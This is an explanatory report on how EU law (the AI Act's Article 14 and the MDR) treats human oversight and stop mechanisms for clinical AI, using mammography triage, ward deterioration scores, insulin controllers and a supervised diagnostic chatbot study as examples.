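# Human oversight and stop mechanisms in clinical AI: effects on safety and on the benefit-risk balance of medical devices

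## What are oversight, stop mechanisms and benefit-risk in clinical AI?

Clinical AI is software that analyses patient data, such as X-ray images, vital signs or glucose readings, and produces a score, a recommendation or a treatment step. Much of it legally counts as a medical device. Human oversight refers to the arrangements that let people understand, monitor, override or halt such a system while it is in use. A stop mechanism is any way to interrupt the system, from pressing a physical button to switching off a hospital's software.

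Article 14 of the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the European Union's general law on AI, requires that people can oversee high-risk systems. The MDR (Regulation (EU) 2017/745), the Union's law on medical devices, centres on the benefit-risk balance, the comparison of a device's expected clinical benefits with its expected harms. RAPS's *Navigating convergence and divergence between the EU MDR and EU AI Act* (2026), an article from a professional society of regulatory specialists, places most AI for diagnosis, monitoring and therapy in the high-risk category and treats the two laws as complementary. They can still conflict, because an override, a pause or a compulsory human check changes what happens to patients, sometimes for the worse.

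### Three example devices

Software that reads screening images is the slowest of the three examples. MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening, randomly assigned 105,934 women either to screening with AI support or to standard practice, in which two radiologists read every examination. The software gave each mammogram a cancer-risk score from 1 to 10, which determined whether a second radiologist read it. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that one radiologist read the images that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10. The software also highlighted suspicious findings, according to The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*.

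If the software and the radiologist both miss a tumour, nobody notices at the time. Doctors may diagnose it months later as an interval cancer, which is a cancer diagnosed between two screening rounds or within two years of the last scheduled round. A false alarm brings a healthy woman back for tests she did not need.

The software eCARTv5 estimates whether an adult patient on a hospital ward will die or need transfer to intensive care in the next 24 hours. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025) describes how the software combines 97 variables, including breathing rate, blood pressure and laboratory results, into a score from 0 to 100, which it recalculates whenever a new observation enters the patient's record. The warning came a median of 16 hours before the patient deteriorated at the moderate-risk threshold, and a median of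 5 hours before at the high-risk threshold. For a quarter of the events, however, the moderate-risk warning came an hour or less ahead.

The score affects care only if clinicians act on it. CHAI's *eCARTv5 Clinical Deterioration Suite*, an entry in a registry of health AI products, describes it as an aid to trained clinical teams, who decide whether to examine the patient, start treatment or call for intensive care. Teams do not always respond to such alerts. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* reports a year-long hospital study of a similar product, whose alerts staff were free to ignore. They reassessed or treated 48.4% of the 2,906 patients who triggered one within 24 hours. The gain can be large when teams do act. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* reports a trial of another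 warning system, CONCERN, in more than 60,000 patients. Care teams saw an hourly risk score, and the risk of death fell by over 35%.

The third device, Insulet's Omnipod 6 algorithm, is a controller that doses insulin for people with diabetes. The United States Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared it in June 2026. A sensor on the body sends glucose readings to the controller. Every five minutes, the controller predicts glucose over the next 60 minutes and calculates a small dose, which a pump delivers (FDA, 2026). The wearer chooses a glucose target, responds to alarms and can still request extra insulin, but nobody approves the automatic doses, which can number 288 a day.

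Errors in insulin delivery affect the body quickly. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for the older Omnipod 5 controller warns that the drug hydroxyurea can make sensor readings falsely high. The controller then delivers too much insulin, which can cause severe hypoglycaemia, a fall in blood sugar so deep that the person needs someone else's help. According to patient guidance from UW Medicine, pump insulin starts to work in 10 to 15 minutes and lasts 4 to 5 hours in most people. Once the pump has delivered a dose, no one can remove it. Too little insulin is also dangerous. Pumps hold no long-acting insulin, so if the supply fails, the risk of ketoacidosis, a build-up of acids in the blood, begins to rise after only a few hours.

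### From advice to autonomous action

The RAPS article distinguishes systems that predict, recommend and decide. A wearable that warns of possible high blood pressure is predicting, while a tool that analyses a CT scan and suggests that a radiologist look at a particular lesion is recommending. The article's example of a system that decides is a closed-loop insulin pump, which adjusts doses without human intervention and typically carries the highest inherent risk. Insulet's summary calls its controller an algorithm and does not use the term AI, but the test under the AI Act is whether the system infers from its input how to produce an output.

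A decision-support system gives a clinician information or a recommendation but leaves the decision to them. An autonomous device's output takes effect without a clinician reviewing that case. eCARTv5 is a decision-support system, while the insulin controller is autonomous in its automated mode.

The mammography software is harder to classify. Its highlighted findings are advice to a radiologist, but in the trial its score also determined how many radiologists read each woman's images, which for most women was one instead of the standard two. If a screening programme let low-scoring images bypass radiologists altogether, the same software would be an autonomous device for those women. Autonomy therefore depends partly on the clinical workflow, which a hospital can change without changing the software.

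### The four acts of oversight

"Oversight" covers several activities that different people carry out at different times. VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), guidance from the German electrical engineering association, lists six abilities that the AI Act expects overseers to have, and *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) gives much the same list. The abilities reduce to four acts: understanding the system, monitoring it, overriding a single output and halting the system.

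Oversight starts with understanding what a device's output means. Among eCARTv5 scores at or above 93, only 9.0% preceded a death or a transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. A nurse who does not know this may read a score of 93 as a 93% risk of deterioration, however carefully she watches the screen. Similarly, an Omnipod user who does not know that hydroxyurea can falsely raise glucose readings has no reason to distrust a high one.

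Monitoring means watching the system, including its inputs, while it runs. In the eCARTv5 study, one of the three health systems used for validation had more gaps in its data on breathing-rate trends than the others, and the score separated deteriorating from stable patients least well there. Churpek and colleagues do not show that the gaps caused the weaker performance, but a hospital would still want to find such a pattern, and no single clinician at a bedside could see it.

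To override is to replace or disregard the software's output in a particular case. A radiologist who judges a highlighted shadow to be harmless overrides the software for that patient, but the software still processes the next examination. An override can be right, but a mistaken one replaces a correct output with a wrong decision.

Halting affects every output until someone restarts the system. The patient then depends on the fallback, which is the care they receive once the system has stopped or a person has set its output aside. When an Omnipod user turns off the automatic controller, the pump keeps delivering background insulin at rates that the user or a clinician programmed in advance. The device can also partially halt itself. After 20 minutes without sensor data, it enters a limited mode and holds background insulin at or below the lower of two rates, the programmed one and one based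 on past use. Designers use such fallbacks to aim for a safe state, in which a halted system leaves the patient at no unacceptable risk.

Not everyone can perform all of these acts. A ward nurse can override a warning score but usually cannot switch off the hospital's software. That decision falls to the deployer, the AI Act's term for the organisation that uses a system under its own authority. The provider, which develops the system and places it on the market, determines which controls it has.

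### Counting errors

Take 1,000 ward patients, of whom 50 will deteriorate in the next day, and suppose that warning software sorts them as follows.

| | Will deteriorate (50) | Will stay stable (950) |
|---|---|---|
| Software gives an alert | 40 true positives | 95 false positives |
| Software gives no alert | 10 false negatives | 855 true negatives |

A false positive is an alert for a patient who stays stable, and a false negative is a missing alert for a patient who deteriorates. Sensitivity is the share of deteriorating patients whom the software flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of stable patients whom it does not flag, here 855 of 950, or 90%. Only 40 of the 135 alerts are correct, about 30%, because stable patients outnumber deteriorating ones by 19 to 1.

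Raising the alert threshold reduces false alarms but misses more cases. When Churpek and colleagues raised the eCARTv5 threshold from 93 to 97, the share of correct alerts rose from 9.0% to 14.2%, while sensitivity fell from 51.8% to 38.6%. These percentages are based on individual scores, many per patient, rather than on patients. Products also differ widely in how they balance the two errors. The review *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care* describes one sepsis detection model with 98% specificity and 26% sensitivity, and another with 64% specificity and 90% sensitivity. The first leaves staff to find most cases unaided, while the second gives them many false alarms to dismiss.

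The same measures apply to people and software working together, and their combined performance is what matters for patients. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports that in the MASAI trial, sensitivity was 80.5% for radiologists with AI support and 73.8% for standard double reading, with specificity at 98.5% in both groups. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. The confidence interval for this difference runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial therefore shows that AI support was not worse by more than the trial's 20% margin, but it does not establish that AI support prevents interval cancers, although some press coverage presented the difference as a 12% cut.

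### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the resulting errors into errors of commission, in which a clinician follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, and errors of omission, in which a clinician fails to act because no alert appeared. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that researchers first described the tendency in aviation.

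People also err by trusting AI too little. *The Current Status and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence in Bladder Cancer* uses the term algorithm aversion for the habit of ignoring or rejecting AI recommendations even when they are correct. Training that only teaches clinicians to be suspicious may reduce over-reliance but increase algorithm aversion, leading them to override correct recommendations.

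### Safeguards in the benefit-risk balance

Regulators, as the RAPS article explains, define a device as safe when its benefits outweigh its risks, whereas patients often think of safety as the absence of harm. Insulet's clearance summary for the Omnipod 6 controller follows the regulators' logic, concluding that the benefits outweigh the risk that remains after the company reduced it as far as it could.

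The pivotal study of the older Omnipod 5 illustrates the benefits and risks of automated insulin dosing. Over three months, children spent 68.0% of their time in the target glucose range, up from 52.5% on their usual treatment, a gain of nearly four hours a day. Adolescents and adults went from 64.7% to 73.9%. Among the 240 participants there were three episodes of severe hypoglycaemia, which the investigators judged unrelated to the device, and one case of ketoacidosis that was possibly related. The study had no separate control group, so part of the improvement may come from the training and attention participants received. If the true benefit is close to that size, though, patients can expect to spend less time in the target range while the controller is switched off.

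An interruption can also come at a bad moment. *Unsupervised home use of an overnight closed‐loop system over 3–4 weeks*, a 2015 analysis of earlier equipment, reports two episodes of severe hypoglycaemia about an hour after a lost wireless connection interrupted automatic control. The algorithm had already suspended insulin because it predicted low glucose. Exercise probably contributed to one episode and a handling error to the other, so the interruption was at most part of the cause.

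A safeguard is part of the device, so its own harms count in the benefit-risk balance. A patient may deteriorate while a compulsory check is carried out. Stopping an automated controller also stops the treatment it delivers. Extra reviews take staff away from other patients. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that AI support cut radiologists' screen-reading workload by 44% in the MASAI trial, and requiring two radiologists to read every image would reverse much of that reduction. The trial did not test AI support combined with double reading for all women, so it does not show how many more cancers such a rule would find.

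Mistaken override is the harm people most easily overlook, because it looks like diligence. In the earlier example of 1,000 ward patients, suppose a nurse must review all 135 alerts before anyone acts. She correctly dismisses 80 of the 95 false alarms but wrongly dismisses 4 of the 40 true ones. Her review spares 80 patients a needless reassessment and leaves 4 deteriorating patients without a response. If one missed deterioration does more harm than 20 needless reassessments, the review makes the ward less safe, even before counting the nurse's time or the delay for the 36 patients whose true alerts she upheld. The review could make the ward safer if the nurse wrongly dismissed no alerts, or if the software raised far more false alarms.

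Whether an oversight or stop mechanism prevents more harm than it causes depends on how often the system is wrong, whether people catch its errors without overturning its correct outputs, how quickly harm follows an error, and how good the fallback is. For example, a second look at a mammogram can wait until the next day, but a check on each insulin dose would have to finish within five minutes, day and night.

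## What does the EU AI Act require, and is a stop button compulsory?

The AI Act's oversight rules require manufacturers to design medical AI so that people can oversee it effectively, but not to fit a physical stop button. The rules list the power to interrupt the system among the abilities overseers should have "as appropriate and proportionate". Most diagnostic and decision-support software will have to meet these rules, but not before 2 August 2028.

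### Which medical devices count as high-risk

The oversight rules apply only to high-risk systems. The European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* explains that a system must meet two conditions to be high-risk under Article 6(1). First, it must be a product covered by one of the safety laws in Annex I of the Act, or a safety component of such a product. Second, that product must need a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks it against the law before sale. Annex I includes the MDR and the IVDR (Regulation (EU) 2017/746), which governs tests on samples such as blood.

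For medical devices, the outside body is a notified body, an organisation that national authorities designate for this work. The device's risk class determines whether the manufacturer needs one. MDCG 2025-6, a guidance document from a coordination group of national device authorities, sets out the results for each class (MDCG, 2025).

| Type of device | Notified body needed, and therefore high-risk? |
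|---|---|
| MDR class I, ordinary | No |
| MDR class I, if sterile, measuring or a reusable surgical instrument | Yes |
| MDR classes IIa, IIb and III | Yes |
| MDR Annex XVI products, which have no medical purpose (such as dermal fillers) | Yes |
| IVDR class A, non-sterile | No |
| IVDR class A, sterile | Yes |
| IVDR classes B, C and D | Yes |
| Devices that a hospital makes for its own use under Article 5(5) | No |

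The law firm Taylor Wessing says that the vast majority of AI devices, including diagnostic imaging and clinical decision-support software, need assessment by a notified body. Products like the mammography reader and the ward warning score would therefore be high-risk in the EU.

The two laws use "risk" differently. A class IIa device is near the bottom of the MDR's scale but is still high-risk under the AI Act. The MDCG points out that a device's MDR class determines its AI Act status, and that the high-risk label does not raise its MDR class.

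Under the last row of the table, image-reading software that a hospital builds under the in-house exemption does not become subject to Article 14 through Article 6(1). Similar software that a hospital buys must comply with Article 14, even though patients face much the same risks.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act to narrow the term "safety component". AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or similar non-safety purposes no longer counts as one, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A feature that adjusts a scanner's display to the light in the room would probably fall outside the term. The change does little for diagnostic software because such software is usually a medical device in its own right.

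### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 is addressed to providers, and its first paragraph requires them to design systems that people can effectively oversee during use. The word "effectively" should rule out oversight in name only, but the paragraph sets no test of effectiveness, such as a share of errors that overseers must catch.

Under Article 14(2), human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, in both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. This aim is narrower than the benefit-risk balance in device law. Losing an effective treatment is also a risk to a patient's health, so Article 14(2) could be read to cover that loss, but it does not require anyone to weigh the loss against the harm that oversight prevents.

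Under Article 14(3), oversight measures must match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For mammography software, the provider might build in a control that hides the highlighted areas and specify that the deployer should have a senior radiologist reread a sample of low-scoring images each month.

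Article 14(4) lists what the provider must enable overseers to do. The mammography software from the MASAI trial shows what each point could mean.

Point (a) covers understanding the system's capacities and limits and monitoring its operation. For instance, a radiologist would need to know if the provider had never tested the software on women with breast implants. To monitor the software, the department could count how many examinations score 10 each week. If the count jumps after the department installs a new X-ray machine, a fault is a more likely cause than a sudden rise in cancer.

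Point (b) requires that overseers can remain aware of automation bias, particularly in systems that inform human decisions, as this one does. It covers only awareness, so a provider could argue that a warning in the training material is enough, even if it doesn't change how radiologists read images.

Interpreting the output correctly comes under point (c). To keep radiologists from reading a score of 9 as a 90% chance of cancer, the provider could show how many women with that score turned out to have the disease. (Article 13 adds separate duties on transparency and instructions for use.)

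Under point (d), the overseer must be able, in any particular situation, to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Because the score also determines who gets a second reading, the first radiologist must be able both to dismiss a highlighted shadow and to send a low-scoring woman to a second reader. A viewer that let the radiologist delete marks but not change the routing would allow only part of the system's output to be overridden.

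Point (e) covers stopping the system. Here, that could mean the department takes the software out of the reading workflow and two radiologists then read every new examination.

Article 14(4) does not oblige a clinician to use these powers on every case. The European Commission's *Article 14* shows only one compulsory human check, in the fifth paragraph, which concerns remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. The article has no such rule for diagnoses, so if a radiologist has to read every image, that duty comes from elsewhere, such as the provider's instructions, national law or the hospital's own policy.

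### The wording of the stop clause

Article 14(4)(e) covers the ability to intervene in the system's operation "or" to interrupt it. Read literally, it lets a provider offer either one. For example, a control that suspends the automatic routing of mammograms while the software continues to score them would intervene in the system's operation without interrupting it. A more cautious provider would offer both, since a court might read the article as requiring both.

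The interruption can happen through a "stop" button "or a similar procedure", so a physical button is not compulsory. A menu command or an administrator's switch would also do. The word "procedure" may also include organisational steps, such as phoning an IT department to disconnect the software from the image archive. It is unclear how similar to a stop button the procedure must be. A phone call that takes two hours to take effect hardly resembles one, and whether that matters depends on how quickly the system can cause harm.

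The procedure must allow the system to "come to a halt in a safe state", but Article 14 does not define this phrase. Grammatically, it describes the system, but Article 14(2) aims to reduce risks to people, so a halt that protected the software but endangered the patient would defeat the clause's purpose. On that reading, the provider has to consider what happens to the patient after the stop, including whether the fallback is good enough.

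The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" appears in the opening words of Article 14(4), so it applies to all five points. It could mean only that the provider chooses a suitable form for each ability, such as a button on a bedside machine or a software setting in a radiology department. It could also mean that the provider may leave out an ability that would be inappropriate for a given device. The second meaning fits the grammar better, because the phrase attaches to whether people "are enabled" to do these things at all. No court can yet have applied the clause to a medical device, because the rules do not bind devices until 2028, and the MDCG stresses that its own reading binds nobody, because the final word on what EU law means belongs to the EU's Court of Justice.

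Some duties apply on either reading. The qualifier does not appear in Article 14(1), so a provider cannot use it to avoid effective oversight altogether. The provider must also choose measures that match the risk and identify them before sale. It can use its judgement to decide which abilities suit the device, what form each takes, and which measures to leave to the hospital.

A provider who omits a stop function will have to justify the choice in writing, because Article 11 requires technical documentation that demonstrates the system's compliance and gives authorities and notified bodies the information they need to assess it. A cautious reading is that some means of intervening or halting is the default, and that the provider must show why a particular device should lack one.

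### How the stop clause changed during drafting

The European Commission's 2021 proposal included the stop button and the "similar procedure", but not the safe state. Parliament adopted its amendments on 14 June 2023. Amendment 319, published in the Official Journal (European Parliament, 2024), added the safe state and an exception. The duty would not apply "if the human interference increases the risks or would negatively impact the performance", judged against the generally acknowledged state of the art. The final law kept the safe state and dropped the exception.

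| | Commission proposal, 2021 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Stop" button or similar procedure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Halt in a safe state | No | Yes | Yes |
| Exception where interference raises risk or harms performance | No | Yes | No |
| Qualifier on all the listed abilities | "as appropriate to the circumstances" | "as appropriate and proportionate to the circumstances" | "as appropriate and proportionate" |

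Neither the amendments nor the final article explains the deletion, which supports two opposite arguments. One is that legislators considered an exception for harmful interruptions and rejected it, so a provider must offer a stop even where using it would raise the risk. Parliament's text supports this view because it contained both the exception and the general qualifier, which suggests that Parliament did not think the qualifier alone was enough.

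The other argument is that the exception became unnecessary. A stop that increases the danger to patients is neither appropriate nor proportionate, works against the aim in Article 14(2), and arguably fails to reach a safe state. This reading is more convincing for interruptions that would injure someone, because under the alternative a rule meant to reduce risk would increase it. The MDCG's guidance also supports this reading for highly autonomous surgery.

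The argument is weaker for the performance half of the dropped exception. If a provider could show that image-reading software is more accurate when nobody interferes with it, Parliament's wording would have given the provider an express ground for leaving out the stop function. Under the final wording, the provider can rely only on proportionality, and it is harder to argue that a stop function is disproportionate because it lowers average accuracy than because it causes injury.

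Even under Parliament's version, clinicians could still have overridden a device. The exception applied only to point (e), so they would have kept the power in point (d) to disregard or reverse an output.

### What a hospital must do

The provider's controls are useful only if someone competent operates them, so Article 26 places duties on the deployer. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer to follow the system's instructions for use and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A radiographer who notices that the mammography software is failing but is not allowed to take it out of use would lack the required authority. The deployer may still decide how to organise its own staff and resources when it carries out the provider's oversight measures.

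Article 4, a separate rule on AI literacy, has applied since February 2025. The Omnibus softened it, so providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The Omnibus did not change Article 26, so the people who oversee a high-risk system will still need the competence their task requires.

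Deployers must also monitor the system and keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months. If they control the input data, they must ensure that it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. For a ward warning score, this could mean checking that nurses' breathing-rate measurements reach the software.

The duty to suspend use is the closest the Act comes to a compulsory stop. If a deployer has reason to think that the system may present a risk as defined in Article 79(1), even when staff follow the instructions, it must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay and suspend use. After a serious incident, the deployer must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

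The duty to suspend in Article 26 has no qualifier like "as appropriate and proportionate". Once a risk meets the threshold, a hospital must suspend use of the system even if patients would be worse off without it. If a hospital suspends its ward warning score, for example, nurses go back to ordinary observation, which may miss patients the score would have caught. The hospital therefore needs a fallback plan before any suspension, although Article 26 does not expressly require one.

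### Why a deployer is not a user

The MDR uses the term "user" rather than "deployer", and defines a user as any healthcare professional or lay person who uses a device. The AI Act's definition of a deployer, quoted in Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers*, excludes anyone who uses a system in a personal non-professional activity. The MDCG concludes that the two terms are not interchangeable.

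In a hospital, the hospital is the deployer and the radiologist is the user, whom the hospital probably also assigns to oversee the device. Instructions that meet the MDR by explaining the device to the radiologist may leave out what the hospital needs to monitor it across thousands of patients. A doctor in a one-person practice would be both deployer and user.

The difference between a user and a deployer matters more at home. Someone who wears an automated insulin controller is a user under the MDR but not a deployer, because her use is personal. If the controller counts as a high-risk AI system, Article 14(4) fits her situation badly, because it is written for systems supplied to a deployer who assigns oversight to particular people. At home, nobody assigns it. A clinic that adjusts the controller's settings remotely might be a deployer, but the definition is unclear on this. Article 14(1)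 still requires a design that people can effectively oversee, and the wearer is the person best placed to oversee the controller during the night.

### When the rules start to apply

The original AI Act would have applied its high-risk rules to medical devices from 2 August 2027. The Digital Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed that date to 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems under product laws such as the MDR. Systems listed in Annex III, which are high-risk because of their area of use, have until 2 December 2027. The Omnibus attributes the delay to late standards and the slow creation of national authorities. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, the regulation was published on 24 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July.

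Parliament wanted to move the MDR and IVDR to Section B of Annex I, where product legislation would have taken over the AI requirements for medical devices. The trade association MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) reports that the Council, which represents the member states, preferred parallel rules and prevailed. Machinery did move to Section B. MedTech Europe, whose members would bear the cost of a second layer of rules, argues that the MDR is already rigorous and that the extra layer adds burden without raising standards. The MDCG, however, notes that the MDR and IVDR do not explicitly address risks specific to AI.

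The industry may still get part of what it wanted. A new Article 2(13) lets the Commission limit specific AI Act requirements where product law gives equivalent or higher protection, provided overall protection does not fall. These requirements include Article 14, and the Commission must adopt the necessary acts by 2 August 2027. The Commission could therefore narrow the stop clause for some devices a year before the clause applies to any of them. A December 2025 proposal to amend the MDR would further reduce the AI Act's role.

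Many devices will remain exempt from the new duties after the starting date. If a provider has lawfully placed at least one unit of a type and model on the market before then, it can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. The exemption covers "operators", a term that includes deployers, so hospitals would not have Article 26 duties for those devices either. Software that changes often may lose the exemption sooner than hardware, depending on which updates authorities treat as significant. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed, which could affect public hospitals if they count as public authorities.

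### Draft standards and guidelines

Providers may eventually get more concrete guidance on effective oversight from a technical standard. The European Commission has asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to draft harmonised standards in ten areas, including human oversight. If a provider follows such a standard, authorities presume that the system meets the corresponding legal requirements unless they can prove otherwise. This presumption applies only after the Commission has reviewed the standard and published its reference in the Official Journal.

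The document on oversight is prEN 18229-3, a draft, as the "prEN" prefix indicates. Serbia's standards institute approved a project in March 2026 to adopt the draft unchanged, according to its catalogue entry, *AI trustworthiness framework* (ISS, 2026). The standard will contain terminology, requirements and guidance on transparency and human oversight. By June 2026, a companion part on logging had reached the enquiry stage, at which national bodies comment on a draft (Smith, *Two standards, one architecture*, 2026). The Commission expected the first harmonised standards for the AI Act during 2026.

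The oversight standard is not specific to any sector, so it is unlikely to settle when a halt is safe for a patient on an insulin pump. To address this kind of gap, the Omnibus requires the Commission to request further standards that help manufacturers comply with both the AI Act and the law governing their products.

Official guidelines are also incomplete. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) covers which systems are high-risk, and was issued for comment ahead of a final version. The amended Act also requires guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, which include Article 14, and on Article 26, but sets no deadline for them. Guidelines on how providers can combine the AI Act's requirements with those of product law are due by 1 August 2027. That leaves manufacturers one year to adapt their designs before the rules apply, and a device that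 needs new oversight controls may also need new usability testing and another review by its notified body.

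## What does stopping mean for a diagnostic or advisory system?

Image-reading software often finishes its analysis before a radiologist opens the patient's file, so there is nothing left to halt if she doubts the result. She can still keep the result from affecting care, and her hospital can keep the software from producing more. "Stopping" diagnostic or advisory software can therefore mean at least six different actions. The speeds in the table are rough estimates because they depend on how each hospital has set up its systems.

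| Kind of stop | Who can do it | How fast | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disregard one result | The clinician handling the case | At once, if someone looks at the result | The clinician's own judgement or a second reader |
| Abort an analysis | An operator or IT staff, sometimes the software itself | Seconds to minutes, if the analysis is still running | A reading without AI |
| Withdraw a result already sent | Staff who control the patient record | Hours to days, if logs show which patients it affects | A fresh reading and, if needed, a call to the patient |
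| End a patient conversation | The patient, a supervising clinician or the software | Seconds | A clinician or the emergency services |
| Switch the tool off across a hospital | Hospital management or an AI committee, with IT staff | Minutes to hours, after a decision that can take weeks | Care as it was before the tool |
| Recall or correct the product | The manufacturer, sometimes on an authority's order | Days to weeks | An earlier version, restricted use or care without the tool |

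### Does oversight attach to each use or to the system?

Manufacturers raised this question a month before the AI Act was published. In a letter titled *Exemplary application of the EU AI Act to medical device use cases* (2024), the German digital health association SVDGV asked the country's economy ministry whether Article 14 requires human oversight of every individual use, and whether people must oversee the technical process or only its results. Four companies supplied examples.

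Carl Zeiss Meditec described software that measures brain areas on MRI scans. The software retrieves images from the hospital's archive and returns its measurements, ideally before the radiologist opens the file. Zeiss asked whether reviewable results are enough for oversight while a system is "in use", or whether someone must be able to oversee the calculation itself. Watching the calculation would add little for this product, because a radiologist can judge the outline of a brain area only once it is finished and she can compare it with the scan.

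CADS makes software that outlines skull bones, detects tumours and fractures, and designs implants. The company asked whether it is enough that someone can review the output manually before the next step. In its example, a technical specialist and the responsible doctor always do so. CADS argued that such a system never harms a patient's health, because specialists discuss every treatment before a patient receives it. The argument depends on the specialists noticing the software's errors, which automation bias makes uncertain.

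Siemens Healthineers submitted software that finds and measures lung nodules. The company wanted manufacturers to decide on a stop button for the medical device as a whole, taking account of its purpose and users. A practical reason for this is that a device with only its nodule detection switched off might still produce a report that looks complete but lists no nodules.

Ada Health's app asks people about their symptoms and suggests possible causes and where to seek care. Its users are lay people at home, so Ada argued that the app has no deployer. The company asked whether it would have to be able to monitor and correct every assessment. It proposed that any device that has passed an outside conformity assessment should automatically count as complying with Article 14(1) to (3). Every device that is high-risk under Article 6(1) must pass such an assessment, so the proposal would have left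 those paragraphs with no separate effect on medical devices.

Article 14 covers both individual results and the system as a whole, but it does not require anyone to check every case. Zeiss's question about timing remains open until the Commission issues its guidelines on Article 14.

The association also warned that interrupting certain technical processes could produce unintended results and itself become a risk. It gave no example, but this could happen with the mammography software from the MASAI trial. If staff aborted the software halfway through a batch, and the reading list treated examinations without a score as low-risk, some women who should have had two readers would get only one. To abort safely, the system would have to mark those examinations as unanalysed and send them for standard double reading. A missing warning score on a ward is similarly dangerous if nurses take an empty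 field to mean that the patient is stable.

### Stopping a single result: prostate MRI

*The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* (Shojaei, Yakar and colleagues, 2026) is a legal analysis that examines oversight case by case in an example workflow and contains no patient data. In the workflow, software sorts prostate MRI scans into confident negatives, uncertain negatives and likely cases of significant cancer. The software's output becomes the final diagnosis for confident negatives, and a radiologist reads all the other scans.

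As a first safeguard, the software automatically withholds a final result when it is uncertain. People can also intervene. If image quality is poor or the output does not fit the scan, the user sends the case to a radiologist and records the reason. If new clinical information later raises suspicion about a man whom the software had cleared, the department records the original output, the decision to escalate and the reason for it. These records can reveal a shared cause. For example, ten overrides for blurred images from the same scanner suggest a problem with that scanner.

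However, someone has to look at a case to override the software, and no radiologist looks at the scans it classifies as negative with high confidence. Shojaei and colleagues therefore add other checks. MRI operators flag faulty images, urologists and pathologists report findings that contradict the software, and radiologists reread a random sample of the cleared scans.

Rereading a small sample of scans is a slow way to find rare errors. Suppose the software clears 1,000 scans and misses a significant cancer in 10 of them. If radiologists reread 5% of the cleared scans, there is about a 40% chance that those 50 scans include at least one of the missed cancers. Rereading every scan would find more of them, but Shojaei and colleagues warn that it would undermine the value of triage. They cite earlier research in which such triage reduced radiologists' workload by 12.5%. A department could instead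 sample more heavily in the first months or after each software update, when it knows least about the error rate.

### Withdrawing a result that has already gone out

Deleting a result from a patient's record does not undo what people have already done because of it. A doctor may have cancelled a biopsy, and the patient may have gone home reassured. To withdraw results properly, the hospital has to find the affected patients, have someone reread their scans and tell anyone whose diagnosis changes.

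Logs make that search manageable. Shojaei and colleagues recommend recording the software version, scanner settings, confidence score, time and any override for each case. If the software turns out to miss cancers under one scanner setting, the hospital can list the men the software cleared under that setting. Without logs, the hospital might have to recheck everyone the software cleared.

The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs may be too short to trace affected patients, because interval breast cancers can appear much later. A hospital that deletes its logs after six months could learn of a pattern of missed cancers and be unable to trace the other women at risk.

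### Ending a conversation with a patient

Among advisory tools, "stop" comes closest to its everyday meaning in conversational systems, because there is a live exchange to interrupt. Ada's app interrupts the exchange when a user reports suicidal thoughts or chest pain that may indicate a heart attack, and tells the user to seek medical attention right away. The user can choose to continue, so the fallback depends on a frightened person following the advice on the screen.

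In a clinic, a doctor can do the stopping. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested Google's AMIE, a chatbot that takes a patient's medical history and suggests possible diagnoses. The study ran at a primary care practice in Boston from April to November 2025. Patients used AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment, while a physician watched the conversation live through a shared screen. The supervisors had instructions to interrupt if any of these criteria applied:

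- there was immediate concern that the patient would harm themselves or others;
- the patient showed significant emotional distress related to the AI;
- the supervisor saw a potential for clinical harm;
- the patient asked to end the session.

Straight after each chat, the supervisor talked to the patient and corrected any errors. The patient then saw a different clinician at the planned appointment, so an interrupted chat would not have left anyone without care. The study began with a pilot of ten patients, then paused as planned while staff reviewed all the data, and they made no changes to the protocol.

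Supervisors stopped none of the 100 completed conversations but spoke up three times. One asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, another explained when the patient should seek emergency care, and a third corrected AMIE when it gave a future date for a past operation.

This result is encouraging but limited. Zero stops in 100 conversations is compatible with a true stop rate of up to about 3%. The team also switched to a faster model after 50 conversations, so each model has only half the evidence. Clinic staff had screened out patients who needed emergency care, and the study excluded mental health complaints and known pregnancies, which removed many of the conversations most likely to need a stop. Because no supervisor used the stop, the study cannot show how quickly or reliably a supervisor would recognise a dangerous exchange.

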